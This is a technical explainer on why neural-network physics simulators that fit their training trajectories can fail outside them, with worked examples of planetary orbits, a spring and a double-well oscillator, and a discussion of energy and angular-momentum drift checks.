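# Out-of-Distribution Failure of Learned Physics Simulators: Why Models That Fit Training Trajectories Can Produce Physically Impossible Motion

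## What a learned physics simulator is and how a test can differ from its training

A learned physics simulator is a neural network trained on examples of motion, recorded or computed, to predict what a physical system does next. It produces whole trajectories, such as a pendulum swinging, water splashing in a tank or a planet orbiting its star, by using each prediction as input for the next. Unlike a conventional simulator, which solves equations that a person wrote down, it relies only on its training examples. This makes it attractive where nobody has the full equations, as with how some materials respond to stress, or where solving them takes too much computation, as with turbulence. *An Extensible Benchmark Suite for Learning to Simulate Physical Systems* (Otness, Gjoka and colleagues, 2021) gives both reasons for the interest in such models.

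A good match to the training examples does not show what the network has learned. The network can reproduce trajectories that its developers held back from training and still predict that a planet will fall into its star when the planet starts a little faster. Researchers study the orbit of a single planet because they know the exact answer and can therefore see what kind of mistake a network makes.

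### State, step and rollout

Take a planet moving around a star that stays fixed at the origin. The state of this system is the set of quantities that fix its future under the law of motion. Position alone is not enough, since a planet at a given point could be heading anywhere. Position and velocity together are enough, as long as the star's mass does not change. The position and velocity at the start are the initial conditions. (Many papers use momentum in place of velocity and write the state as a pair, q for position and p for momentum. For a body of known mass the two descriptions are equivalent.)

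A learned simulator is a function f, with adjustable weights, that takes the state at one moment and returns a prediction of the state a short time later:

x(t+1) = f(x(t))

Training adjusts the weights until the predictions come close to the true next states. The usual measure is the mean squared error, which is the squared difference between the predicted and true next states, averaged over all the examples. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, train their models this way on single steps and supply the masses and the strength of gravity as extra inputs. In a variant, the network predicts the state's rate of change, and a standard numerical method uses it to compute the next state. Otness and colleagues tested both this variant and direct prediction of the next state.

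To produce a trajectory, called a rollout, the network computes x(1) from x(0), then uses x(1) as input to compute x(2), and so on. From the second step onwards its input is its own output, so a small error on single steps from true states only weakly predicts how accurate the rollout will be.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately simple planetary version of this. They computed orbits around a fixed star and recorded the planet's position every 0.2 time units, for 100 points per trajectory. Their network receives only positions, which is enough because two successive positions imply a velocity. In a test, it receives the first 50 points and generates the next 50, which cover a little over one and a half turns of a circular orbit of radius 1. In the simplest version of the model, the error grew so quickly that the predicted planet often ended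 up in the star or flew off to infinity.

Their network is a transformer, the design behind current language models. It processes a sequence and bases each prediction on the earlier entries, using weights it computes for that prediction. Graph networks are another common choice. They represent each object as a node and apply one learned function to every interacting pair, so the same network can run with three objects or thirty. Video models predict future images, or compressed descriptions of images, and have to recover the state from pixels. This is hard because a single frame shows where things are but not how fast they move. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, use both coordinates and images. They train one transformer on planets' coordinates and separate models on small pictures of pendulums and springs.

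### One law, several kinds of orbit

Newton's equation for the planet is

d²r/dt² = −GM r / |r|³

where r is the vector from the star to the planet, |r| its length, G the gravitational constant and M the star's mass. The cube looks odd for an inverse-square law, but one power of it only cancels the length of the vector on top. What remains is a pull towards the star that weakens with the square of the distance. The planet's own mass drops out.

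Two quantities stay constant along every solution. Per unit of the planet's mass, they are

energy: E = v²/2 − GM/|r|

angular momentum: h = x·v_y − y·v_x

with v the speed, x and y the planet's coordinates, and v_x and v_y the components of its velocity. Energy by itself decides whether the planet stays, as the University of Maryland's *Conic Sections* handout notes. With negative energy the orbit is a circle or an ellipse. At zero or above it is a parabola or a hyperbola, and the planet never comes back.

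The size and shape of the orbit follow from two more formulas listed in *General Equations* (Richardson, 2005), E = −GM/(2a) and h = √(GMa(1 − e²)). Here a is the semi-major axis, half the long diameter of the ellipse, and e is the eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 as the ellipse stretches. In units where GM = 1, a planet launched from a distance of 1, at right angles to the line to the star, has E = v²/2 − 1 and h = v, where v is its launch speed. The first formula then gives a = 1/(2 − v²). Substituting this into the second gives 1 − e² = v²(2 − v²), so e = |v² − 1|, and the launch speed alone determines the size and shape of the orbit.

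Liu and colleagues trained on semi-major axes from 0.5 to 2 and eccentricities from 0 to 0.8, also with GM = 1 and always starting at the point nearest the star. That makes it easy to see which launches their training data could contain:

| Launch speed | Energy | Eccentricity | Orbit | Within those training ranges? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.50 | 0 | circle of radius 1 | yes |
| 1.2 | −0.28 | 0.44 | ellipse reaching out to 2.57 | yes |
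| 1.3 | −0.155 | 0.69 | ellipse reaching out to 5.45 | no |
| √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 | 1 | parabola, escape | no |
| 1.5 | 0.125 | 1.25 | hyperbola, escape | no |

The launch at speed 1.3 has an eccentricity and a starting distance within the training range, and its speed is ordinary for planets on smaller orbits. But this distance and speed together give a semi-major axis of 3.23, while the training orbits stop at 2. Someone who checked distance and speed separately would miss that no training orbit passes through this state.

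### Six ways to depart from training

A test is out of distribution when its cases come from a different distribution than the training data. For a moving system, this can happen in at least six ways, which place quite different demands on a model.

The simplest way a test can differ from training is in its initial conditions, such as a faster launch around the same star under the same law. Otness and colleagues test this with a mass on a spring. Their training trajectories start at a distance between 0.2 and 1 from the centre of the position-momentum plane, and the shifted test trajectories start between 1 and 1.2, so they have more energy.

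A test can also change a physical parameter, such as the mass of the star or the amount of friction. It then matters whether the model can detect the change from its input. In Liu and colleagues' data, GM equals 1 in every orbit, so a network that takes in only the last two positions cannot distinguish a heavier star from the usual one. Its failure would reflect missing information rather than a failure to learn the law of gravity. A longer stretch of the path would reveal the heavier star, because the path curves more. But a model can fail even when it is given the parameters. In *PhysiCalWorld* (2026), a comparison model receives the true physical parameters directly, and its accuracy still fell sharply when the damping was below or above the interval used in training.

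A test can also differ from training in the number of bodies. Christou and colleagues trained on systems with one planet and tested on systems with four. All four model versions in that comparison had a larger average error than the rule "each planet stays where it was last observed". The test also changed the spread of masses, so the number of planets may not be the only cause. *ACWM-Phys* (2026), a benchmark for video models that respond to actions, has a similar test in which the model must predict what happens when the number of pushed cubes differs from training.

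Lengthening the rollout does not change the planet or the law. Wang and colleagues run their models for 2,000 steps, a hundred times the training horizon. Even from an ordinary starting state, the model's own errors accumulate and lead it into states unlike those it was trained on.

A more radical test changes the law itself. Wang and colleagues train on gravity that attracts and test on gravity that repels. They treat this as a changed law, although it only requires a negative value of G and could be classed as a parameter change. Their choice seems right, since under repulsion no orbit closes and the motion differs in kind. *Towards out-of-distribution generalizable predictions of chemical kinetics properties* (2023) sets out the general machine learning terms for this distinction. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule from input to output stays the same, while in concept shift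 the rule changes. A model can follow a changed rule only if something in its input indicates the change, as the value of G does in Wang and colleagues' test.

Finally, the model's task can change while the physics stays the same. For example, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) took a transformer trained to predict planets' positions and fine-tuned it to output the force on the planets.

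Tests often change several of these at once, which makes the cause of a bad score unclear. *WorldParticle* (2026), which describes a transformer that simulates fluids and other materials as particles, reports separate results for new starting and boundary conditions, longer rollouts, new shapes and new particle densities. Christou and colleagues go further with paired tests that change one parameter and keep the other random draws the same.

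### Rare conditions and conditions never seen

A test case can be called "out of distribution" whether or not it could have occurred in training. The training support is the range of states, initial conditions and parameters that can occur in training. *Bridging Physics-based and Data-driven modeling for Learning Dynamical Systems* (2020) uses this range to distinguish interpolation, where the test domain is a subset of the training domain, from extrapolation, where it is not. It applies the distinction separately to the data and to the parameters, regardless of how often a condition occurred in training.

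How often a kind of case appears in training matters a good deal in practice, even when the case lies inside the training support. Christou and colleagues tested planets with an eccentricity of 0.75, which their training distribution included but made rare. It strongly favoured rounder orbits, and only about one training orbit in a hundred had an eccentricity that high or higher. For their transformer that predicts positions relative to the star, the mean squared error in position was 0.26 squared astronomical units on the matched reference set and 1.63 at eccentricity 0.75 (one astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). Some of that sixfold rise may come from the orbits themselves, since a planet on a long ellipse passes its star very quickly and a small timing error there produces a large position error. Either way, the rise is not evidence about extrapolation, because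 the network had trained on some orbits like these.

Models do not always do worse when tested outside the support of the training distribution. Otness and colleagues trained on fluid flowing past round obstacles with radii between 0.05 and 0.1, then tested with radii between 0.025 and 0.05. None of their methods did measurably worse, which they attribute to the small number of parameters needed to describe the initial conditions. *Generative Adaptation of Dynamics to Environmental Shifts via Weight-space Diffusion* (2025) notes that standard out-of-domain tests often only interpolate between parameter values already seen. It uses a harder test, training on flows in which two parameters are both high and testing on flows in which both are low. Every method struggled. Generalization is also limited in principle, because the system may follow a different law in a region of state space absent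 from training, as *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) points out.

### Impossible motion and motion that is merely wrong

A predicted motion is physically impossible if it breaks a conservation law that applies to the system, or a constraint such as solidity, which forbids two solid bodies from occupying the same space. Whether a motion is impossible depends on the system's starting state. A planet launched at a speed of 1.5 should escape to infinity, but one launched at 1.2 cannot, because its energy would have to rise from −0.28 to at least zero with nothing to supply the increase. The slower planet also cannot fall into the star, because its energy and angular momentum together keep it at a distance of 1 or more.

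Other errors break no physical law. Suppose a network treats the launch at 1.2 as a launch at 1.1 but makes no other error. The predicted planet then follows an ellipse of eccentricity 0.21 that reaches out to only 1.53. Energy and angular momentum are constant from the first predicted state onwards, so a planet could move this way, but not one launched at 1.2. The predicted planet may also follow the right ellipse, with the correct energy and angular momentum, but run late by a fixed time. Drift is the change in a quantity that should stay constant, and Christou and colleagues warn that "a conserved but incorrect orbit can have low drift", so they report it alongside the error in position.

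With friction, mechanical energy should fall, and it is impossible for it to rise without a push. The numerical solutions that serve as ground truth also conserve energy only approximately (in Wang and colleagues' gravity data it varies by about one percent), so any test for impossible motion needs a tolerance.

### Heuristic and mechanistic, judged by behaviour

A heuristic is a rule that predicts well on the training distribution but does not express the law that generated the motion. A mechanistic model's predictions follow from that law, so they stay correct wherever the law holds. A heuristic need not be crude. For example, the rule "fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it" is correct for every planet bound to a single star, including one launched at a speed of 1.3, which is outside Liu and colleagues' training ranges. They call such a model Keplerian. A Newtonian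 model instead computes the force from the current state and steps the motion forward. The two can agree arbitrarily closely on bound orbits. At a launch speed of 1.5, the path is a hyperbola, which no ellipse fits for long, but the same force computation still applies.

"Mechanistic" and "heuristic" both describe what a model does, regardless of its internal structure. One could search the network's internal activations for a force, but Vafa and colleagues point out that several different quantities may be readable there, and that finding one does not show that the network uses it. Behavioural evidence is also limited. A clear failure counts against calling a model mechanistic if the law still holds and the input contains everything needed, but a success is evidence only for the conditions tested. A network that gets the launch at 1.3 right but bends the launch at 1.5 back into an ellipse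 is relying on a heuristic, even though it has extrapolated well beyond its training.

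## Why fitting the training trajectories does not fix the law of motion

Suppose a network has trained on planets that stayed between 0.5 and 2 units from their star, and that it reproduces the force at those distances exactly. Adding any function that is zero at those distances, whatever its values elsewhere, gives a new force that fits every training trajectory equally well. The training loss measures only this fit, so it is the same for both forces and cannot be used to identify the true one.

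Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* They use a bump, a continuous function that equals 1 at a chosen point and 0 outside a small ball around it. If the training trajectories leave a gap in the space of possible states, using a bump to change the true law inside the gap gives a different law with exactly the same training trajectories. The data therefore identify the law uniquely among continuous laws only if the trajectories come arbitrarily close to every possible state.

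Held-out trajectories from the training distribution do not help, because they leave the same gaps. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar error on held-out data. These predictors can behave differently on other distributions.

When a system conserves energy, a few trajectories are also not enough to determine its law. A circular orbit of radius 1 is consistent with a pull of 1/r², a constant pull of 1, or a spring-like pull of r, because all three equal 1 at that distance. Elliptical orbits are ambiguous too. Multiplying the true force by 1 + (E − E₀), where E is the energy of the current state and E₀ is the energy of the training orbit, leaves that orbit unchanged but alters the force on any orbit with a different energy. With a hundred training orbits,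 the product of the hundred corresponding energy differences can replace E − E₀. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that no single trajectory determines the law of a system with a conserved quantity, even if only very smooth laws are considered. A single trajectory of a chaotic system may cover enough of the state space to determine the law, but a planet orbiting a single star is not chaotic.

In principle, one could rule out bumps and other contrived functions by allowing only analytic functions, which a power series reproduces near every point. The function 1/r² is analytic except at r = 0. Two analytic functions that agree exactly throughout a region agree everywhere, so exact data from 0.5 to 2 would determine the force at all distances. But a trained network agrees with its data only approximately, so its force can still be wrong outside that range. For example, adding 0.001·(r/2)¹⁰ to the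 force changes it by at most 0.001 inside the training range and by almost 10,000 at r = 10.

Several laws of motion can fit the same training trajectories, so the network's inductive bias, its tendency to learn some kinds of function over others, determines which one it learns.

### How networks continue a curve beyond their data

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise, so these networks can only compute functions made of straight pieces. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) describe in *Exactness at Inference* how such a network fits a curve with many short pieces inside the training range. Beyond the last data point, there is no data to make the function bend again, so the outermost piece continues indefinitely.

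In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the predictions of ReLU networks usually straighten out soon after leaving the training range, instead of continuing along the true curve. They trained networks on several curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, along directions leading away from the origin. The lines explained more than 99 percent of the variation in the predictions. The paper also proves that the predictions approach a straight line at a rate inversely proportional to the distance. The proof covers only two-layer networks in an idealised limit of infinite width and tiny training steps, but the experiments showed the same behaviour across depths, widths and learning rates.

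Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. Sigmoid and tanh units level off for large inputs, and Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that networks built from them approach a constant far from the data. GELU units, common in transformers, behave more like ReLU. When Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network on x² between −3 and 3, it returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

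*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports yet another tendency. As inputs move away from the training distribution, predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input at all. Rocha and colleagues reconcile this with straight-line growth by pointing to the kind of network. Layers that rescale the internal signals keep the output bounded, as do outputs in the form of probabilities, while a plain network that takes a few numbers and returns an unrestricted number has no such limit. A simple force predictor is of that plain kind. (Some simulators trained on video seem instead to imitate the nearest training case.)

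Changing a network's inductive bias without changing its training data can make extrapolation better or worse. Dakhmouche and Gorji replaced a standard sigmoid network with a combination of subnetworks of different depths. The mean squared error beyond the training range fell from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine wave, but rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on the tanh function, which a standard sigmoid network is well suited to extrapolate. An inductive bias helps when it suits the underlying law, and the training data may not show whether it does.

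### A planet repelled by its star

The consequences for motion can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Let a network reproduce the force 1/r² perfectly for r from 0.5 to 2, in units where GM = 1, and continue it as a straight line beyond. At r = 2 the pull is 0.25 and falls by 0.25 per unit of distance, so the continuation is

F(r) = 0.25 − 0.25(r − 2)

where a positive F is a pull towards the star. The line reaches zero at r = 3. Farther out F is negative and the star repels the planet, more strongly the farther away it is. A real network would match neither the force nor the slope perfectly, but a line that slopes downwards must cross zero somewhere.

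A planet launched sideways from r = 1 at a speed of 1.35 has a true energy of 1.35²/2 − 1 = −0.08875, so its orbit is a long ellipse with semi-major axis 5.63 and eccentricity 0.82. The planet slows as it climbs, passes r = 10 at a speed of 0.15 and turns back at r = 10.27.

Under the learned force, the planet moves correctly as far as r = 2. To find its speed after that, one needs the potential energy that belongs to the learned force, which is the work done against the pull. Up to r = 2 this is −1/r, as usual. Adding up the straight-line force from there gives

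U(r) = −0.375 − (r − 3)²/8

The sum v²/2 + U(r) keeps its starting value of −0.08875, and so

v² = 0.5725 + (r − 3)²/4

At r = 3, where the pull falls to zero, the planet still has an outward radial speed of 0.61. Beyond that distance, the force pushes it away from the star.

| Distance r | True pull | Learned pull | True speed | Speed under learned force | True energy under learned force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
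| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.91 | −0.089 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.76 | −0.047 |
| 4 | 0.063 | −0.25 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.161 |
| 6 | 0.028 | −0.75 | 0.39 | 1.68 | 1.245 |
| 10 | 0.010 | −1.75 | 0.15 | 3.58 | 6.311 |

A planet that should almost have come to a halt at r = 10 is travelling at 3.58, more than twice its launch speed.

This rollout would pass two obvious checks, conservation of angular momentum and conservation of the learned force's own energy. The learned force always points along the line to the star, so angular momentum stays at 1.35. The force also depends only on distance, so its own energy, v²/2 + U(r), stays at −0.08875. The failure shows up only in the true energy, v²/2 − 1/r, which rises from −0.089 to 6.31, a change of 72 times its starting magnitude. Computing the true energy requires knowing the true law, or at least the true potential.

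The failure also sets in abruptly. Any planet launched sideways from r = 1 at a speed between 1 and 1.15 stays within r = 2, so its rollout is exact however long it runs, and tests limited to these launches would not reveal the error. A planet launched at 1.2 should turn back at r = 2.57, but under the learned force it escapes because the weakened pull between r = 2 and r = 3 is slightly too weak to stop it.

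A network whose output levels off can fit the same data. If, for simplicity, its pull stays at 0.25 everywhere beyond r = 2, the planet launched at 1.35 no longer escapes. The pull is too strong, so the planet turns back at 3.31, less than a third of the true distance. Both networks have zero training loss, and each conserves angular momentum and the energy defined by its own learned force.

Some recent work on learned gravity accounts for the limits of the training range. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) evaluates the true energy on the learned rollout, which is the check that works here. It also stops counting a trajectory once the trajectory leaves the range where training was valid, as 11 of the 100 test trajectories did. This cutoff is reasonable for measuring accuracy inside the range, but it would miss the repelled planet. *Learning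 Schwarzschild Geodesic Motion with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) accurately reproduces orbits around a black hole between 50 and 300 units from the centre, where one unit is half the horizon's radius. It leaves open how accurate the model would be much farther out, where gravity is nearly Newtonian.

### Systems that can settle in more than one place

The planet example depends on one assumed continuation. Göring, Hess and colleagues treat the problem more generally in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, for systems that can settle into several kinds of long-term behaviour. Each such behaviour, for instance coming to rest at a particular point, is an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it form its basin of attraction.

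Their main example is the Duffing oscillator, which one can picture as a ball rolling with friction in a bowl with two hollows. Its equations are

dx/dt = y

dy/dt = ay − bx − cx³

with x the position and y the velocity. With a = −1/2, b = −1 and c = 1/10, the ball comes to rest at x = 3.16 or x = −3.16, depending on where and how fast it starts. (It can also stop on the ridge in between, but almost no starting state leads there.) Training data from one basin contain only balls that end up in one of the hollows.

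Göring and colleagues call a problem strictly learnable if every model in the chosen class that has zero error on the training basins also has zero error on the others. They prove two results that differ in what the modeller knows beforehand.

If the modeller supplies a library of candidate terms that includes the right ones, such as x, y and x³, a single trajectory from one basin is usually enough to determine the law. The exception is a trajectory on which some combination of the library terms cancels out, because the data then don't determine which terms belong in the law. This happens on the circular orbit described earlier, where the three laws coincide at r = 1. Göring and colleagues note that for some energy-conserving systems every trajectory may be an exception.

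If the class contains every law with continuous first derivatives, the problem is not strictly learnable, because infinitely many laws have zero error in the training basins and an error above some fixed amount elsewhere. This holds for any training loss. The result does not strictly apply to a planet, which moves without friction and so has no attractor, but the bump argument covers that case.

The theorem proves that bad models exist, but not that training will find them. To see how often it does, Göring and colleagues trained three common types of model, 50 times each, on four Duffing trajectories from one basin. The models matched the training trajectories but generally failed to reproduce the other basin. More trajectories from the same basin did not help, but data from both basins quickly did, so the networks were large enough to learn both.

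A further experiment suggests that training moves models away from the right answer. The researchers continued training 20 models that handled both basins correctly, using data from only one basin. The error in the other basin rose about 20-fold, while the error in the training basin hardly changed. A model that is right everywhere has no advantage in training loss over one that is right only in the training basin, so the loss does not keep the model correct in the other basin. They also found that freshly initialised networks, at the usual scale of random weights, had only one resting point, which favours laws with a single attractor from the start.

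Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, got a very different result on the same oscillator using a reservoir computer, a network with fixed random connections in which training adjusts only a final linear layer. Trained on ten trajectories from one basin, a 75-unit network predicted the resting point in the other basin and assigned most starting states to the correct basin. On a harder system, a pendulum swinging over three magnets, a larger version trained on one basin predicted the right magnet 67 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for guessing the nearest magnet.

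This is consistent with the theorem, which allows some models that fit one basin to be right about the other. Norton and colleagues suggest that their training method favours simple solutions, and a simple continuation happens to be correct here. The training data probably also included information about the other basin, because a ball that starts far out has enough energy to cross both hollows several times before friction leaves it in one of them. When the researchers restricted the starting positions and velocities in training to between −4 and 4, instead of −10 and 10, the model missed the second resting point and predicted a false one near x = 1.11.

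The same difficulty arises with physical parameters. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026) considers models that learn a family of systems, such as a fluid heated at different strengths. In the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection, the heating affects only one of the nine coefficients relating the variables to their rates of change. A learned model typically lets all nine depend on it. Training on a limited range of heating leaves small false dependences in the other eight, and the resulting errors in those coefficients grow in proportion to how far the heating moves outside that range. Eventually the model can predict a change of regime that never happens. Penalising unneeded dependences reduced the problem.

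### When more data helps

A natural reply is that the network simply needs more data. Whether that works depends mostly on where the new data come from.

Extending the range of the training data moves the failure outward. A network that has learned 1/r² exactly out to a distance R and continues along the tangent predicts zero pull at 1.5R and repulsion beyond. With training out to r = 7, it would still predict that the planet launched at speed 1.35 escapes. With training out to r = 8, the predicted planet would return, but only after reaching r = 10.8 instead of 10.27. The network predicts the whole orbit correctly only if the training data reach the orbit's farthest point, and a slightly faster planet will again go beyond them. Extending the range may be enough for an application with a known range of conditions, since the training data can cover all of them, but no finite range is enough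 for planets that escape to infinity.

Variety tends to matter more than quantity. In Norton and colleagues' experiments, a few trajectories with widely spread starting states gave useful predictions, while many from a narrow range did not. Once the spread was wide enough, data from one basin worked about as well as data from both. *Towards Generalizable PDE Dynamics Forecasting via Physics-Guided Invariant Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for equations that describe quantities varying in space and time. When training data were limited, drawing them from more physical settings made forecasts for new settings more reliable.

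In a narrow case, finite coverage provably suffices for unlimited extrapolation. Xu and colleagues show that, in their idealised limit, a ReLU network learns a linear function everywhere if there are enough training data and they extend in every direction from the origin. Gravity is not linear in position, but one can sometimes rewrite the problem so that the part left to the network is linear. The researchers trained graph networks to predict the velocities of several bodies attracting one another, and the networks extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. They then supplied, for each pair of bodies, the mass of the attracting body times the vector to it, divided by the cube of the distance. The networks could have computed this quantity themselves, but supplying it left only a weighted sum to learn, and extrapolation improved. This improvement depended on the researchers already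 knowing the law of gravity.

More data from the same range improves the fit there without correcting the predictions outside it. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² between −3 and 3 with a small ReLU network of fixed size. Increasing the number of training points from 5 to 150 reduced the error inside the range by a factor of about eight. The network used 10 bends at first and 12 at the end, so the gain came mostly from placing them better. In the planet example, extra data between 0.5 and 2 would likewise make the learned force near r = 2 more accurate. The slope of the last straight piece would then be more reliably close to −0.25, and the network would more consistently predict that the star repels distant planets.

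More data can make the error harder to notice. A common way to judge how far to trust a prediction is to train several networks and check whether their predictions agree. If more data push all the networks towards the same straight line, their predictions will agree on a force that does not exist. Rocha and colleagues report such a case, in which groups of networks made confident but wrong predictions for inputs far from the training data, even though that data and the exact rule together determined the answer.

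More training data can also make rollouts worse. In *How more data can hurt*, Zhang, Roque dos Santos and Cornelius (2024) studied a model, related to the reservoir computer, that predicts the next state from the current state and some earlier ones. As they added training data, its single-step predictions improved, but its rollouts could become unstable. Increasing the penalty on large weights along with the amount of data prevented the instability, as did adding a carefully chosen amount of noise during training. In one experiment on built-in physics, more data even worsened the extrapolation itself.

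## How errors build up over a long prediction, and what conservation checks reveal

The planet launched at 1.35 in the last section left the training range because its true orbit goes outside that range. A rollout can also leave the range when the true motion stays inside it. The first prediction is slightly wrong, so the second input lies slightly off the true trajectory. The second prediction then contains a new error plus the effect of the old one, which the model may have enlarged or reduced. In training, every input was a correct state, a practice called teacher forcing, so the training loss did not measure how the model responds to its own errors. *When Do Autoregressive Sequence Models Forecast Physical Wavefields?* (2026) cites work going back to 2015 on this mismatch between training and rollout.

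*TRACE* (2026) describes how the errors of a granular-material simulator gradually shift its rollouts away from the training data. Adding random noise to the training inputs helps only partly, because the noise is small and independent, while the model's errors are correlated across space and time.

### How one error becomes the next

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, write this process as an exact identity. Let u(n) be the true state after n steps, P the true one-step update, f the learned one, and e(n) the rollout's error, meaning the predicted state minus the true one. Then

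e(n+1) = [f(u(n) + e(n)) − f(u(n))] + [f(u(n)) − P(u(n))]

The second bracket is the error of a single step from a true state, and training minimises it. Call it d(n). The first bracket is the old error after the model has carried it forward one step. While the error is small, a linear approximation is good enough:

e(n+1) ≈ J(n)·e(n) + d(n)

Here J(n) is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the model's prediction with respect to its input, taken at the true state. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) derives the same recursion and points out that training and validation control only d, while researchers rarely examine J.

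A one-dimensional case with constant J and d shows how much J matters. Applying the recursion n times from a correct start gives

e(n) = d·(1 + J + J² + … + J^(n−1))

Suppose three models have the same single-step error, d, but different values of J. With J = 1, the error after 1,000 steps is 1,000 times d. With J = 1.01 it is about 2.1 million times d, and with J = 0.99 it never exceeds 100 times d.

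For a state with several components, the eigenvalues of J play this role. They are the factors by which J stretches or shrinks an error along particular directions. Ainslie and colleagues computed these eigenvalues for 29 models of a standard equation for chaotic waves. Models that predict the next state directly tended to have eigenvalues well above 1 in size, and their rollouts diverged quickly. Models that predict a rate of change, which a numerical method then uses to compute the next state, had eigenvalues close to 1, and early in the rollout their error grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

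In a chaotic system, some error growth comes from the true dynamics, which amplify any small difference, and training cannot remove it. Bangera and Gupta separate this growth from the model's own contribution by computing the error that would result if the true dynamics carried forward the model's single-step errors, then dividing the actual error by that error. They also fine-tuned models to bring their Jacobians closer to the true one. This reduced the rollout error by more than 10 percent in all 20 training runs where the ratio was at least 4, but in only 1 of the 34 where it was at most 1.25. A planet's orbit around a single star is not chaotic, so exponential growth in its prediction error comes from the model.

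Collisions amplify errors too, because a small change in where two bodies touch can change the direction they rebound. In scenes with 270 objects, *RiCo* (2026) reports that errors in position and orientation stayed fairly small at first and rose faster once collisions became frequent.

### A spring that gains a thousandth per step

A mass on a spring gives a numerical example of how errors build up. With a mass and stiffness of 1, the energy is (x² + v²)/2, where x is position and v is velocity. On a plot of velocity against position, the true motion is a circle around the origin. Each time step of 0.1 rotates the state by 0.1 radians, so one full oscillation takes about 63 steps.

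Suppose a learned simulator turns the state by exactly the right angle but also enlarges its distance from the origin by 0.1 percent. The squared error of a single step is then one millionth of the squared size of the state, which most developers would consider an excellent fit. Repeated, the same factor compounds:

| Steps | Amplitude, relative to the true one | Energy, relative to the true one |
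|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.001 | 1.002 |
| 20 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 500 | 1.65 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 2,000 | 7.4 | 54 |

After 2,000 steps, or about 32 oscillations, the amplitude is 7.4 times too large and the energy about 54 times too large. A test over 20 steps would have shown an error of 2 percent.

The spring also illustrates Bangera and Gupta's ratio. Each single-step error is 0.1 percent of the true state. If the true dynamics carried these errors forward without enlarging them, 2,000 of them would add up to twice the size of the true state. The actual error is 6.4 times the size of the true state, so the ratio is 3.2. Roughly two thirds of the error comes from the model enlarging its earlier errors.

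The example probably understates the model's error. If the training data contained amplitudes up to 1, a rollout starting at 0.9 would pass that limit after 106 steps, less than two oscillations. The table assumes that the factor stays at 1.001 from then on, but outside the training range it could take any value.

Learned simulators can also shrink the motion. *LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) trains models on clips of eight steps. A model that shrinks its state by 1 percent per step still has 92 percent of it after eight steps, a loss barely visible in training, but only about 60 percent after 50. In the paper's experiments, two standard kinds of predictor shrank the predicted motion on all five systems tested, which included pendulums and a mass on a spring. This is easy to overlook in a video of a pendulum, because real pendulums also slow down.

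### Checks on energy, angular momentum and constraints

The most common check is the relative energy drift:

energy drift = max |E(n) − E(0)| / |E(0)|

E(n) is the true energy formula applied to the predicted state after n steps, and the maximum is over all steps so far. Cieśliński and Jurgielewicz (2025) use this running maximum for planetary orbits in *An explicit integrator uniform in the true anomaly*. It includes errors that appear and then disappear, which a comparison of the first and last states would miss. For the spring, the drift after 2,000 steps is about 53.

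Dividing by E(0) makes the drift misleading for orbits with energy near zero. A planet launched at a speed of 1.4 from a distance of 1 has an energy of only −0.02, so an absolute error of 0.02 counts as a drift of 100 percent. At exactly the escape speed, the energy is zero and the formula is undefined. For launches near that speed, the absolute change is a better measure.

Angular momentum has an analogous check:

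angular-momentum drift = max |h(n) − h(0)| / |h(0)|

In three dimensions, h is a vector, and its direction matters as well as its length because a change in direction means the orbit has tilted. Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026), in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, therefore measure the change in h by the length of the vector h(n) − h(0), without dividing by anything.

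In one experiment, an ordinary network trained on 60 nearly circular or moderately stretched orbits was tested on orbits drawn in the same way. After 10 time units, about 1.6 orbits, the energy had drifted by up to 0.33 and the angular momentum by up to 0.76, averaged over five training runs. Circular orbits at the experiment's starting distances have energies between −0.56 and −0.36 and angular momenta between 0.95 and 1.18. The errors had therefore become comparable to the quantities themselves, even though the test orbits started under conditions like those in training.

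Checking both energy and angular momentum is useful. Kemunto and colleagues also trained a Hamiltonian network, which learns an energy function and derives the motion from it. In its predictions, energy drifted by 0.042, roughly a tenth of a typical value, while angular momentum drifted by 0.18, roughly a sixth. Angular momentum is constant only if the energy function stays the same when the whole system is rotated, and their network did not have this symmetry built in.

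With friction, energy should fall, so only a rise counts against the model:

forbidden energy gain = max(0, E(n) − E(0)) / |E(0)|

*PDECheck* (Shikhman, 2026) includes this formula in a software package for auditing learned simulators. The formula compares each state with the initial state, so a rollout can lose energy, regain some of it without any push, and still score zero. Comparing each state with the one before it catches this case.

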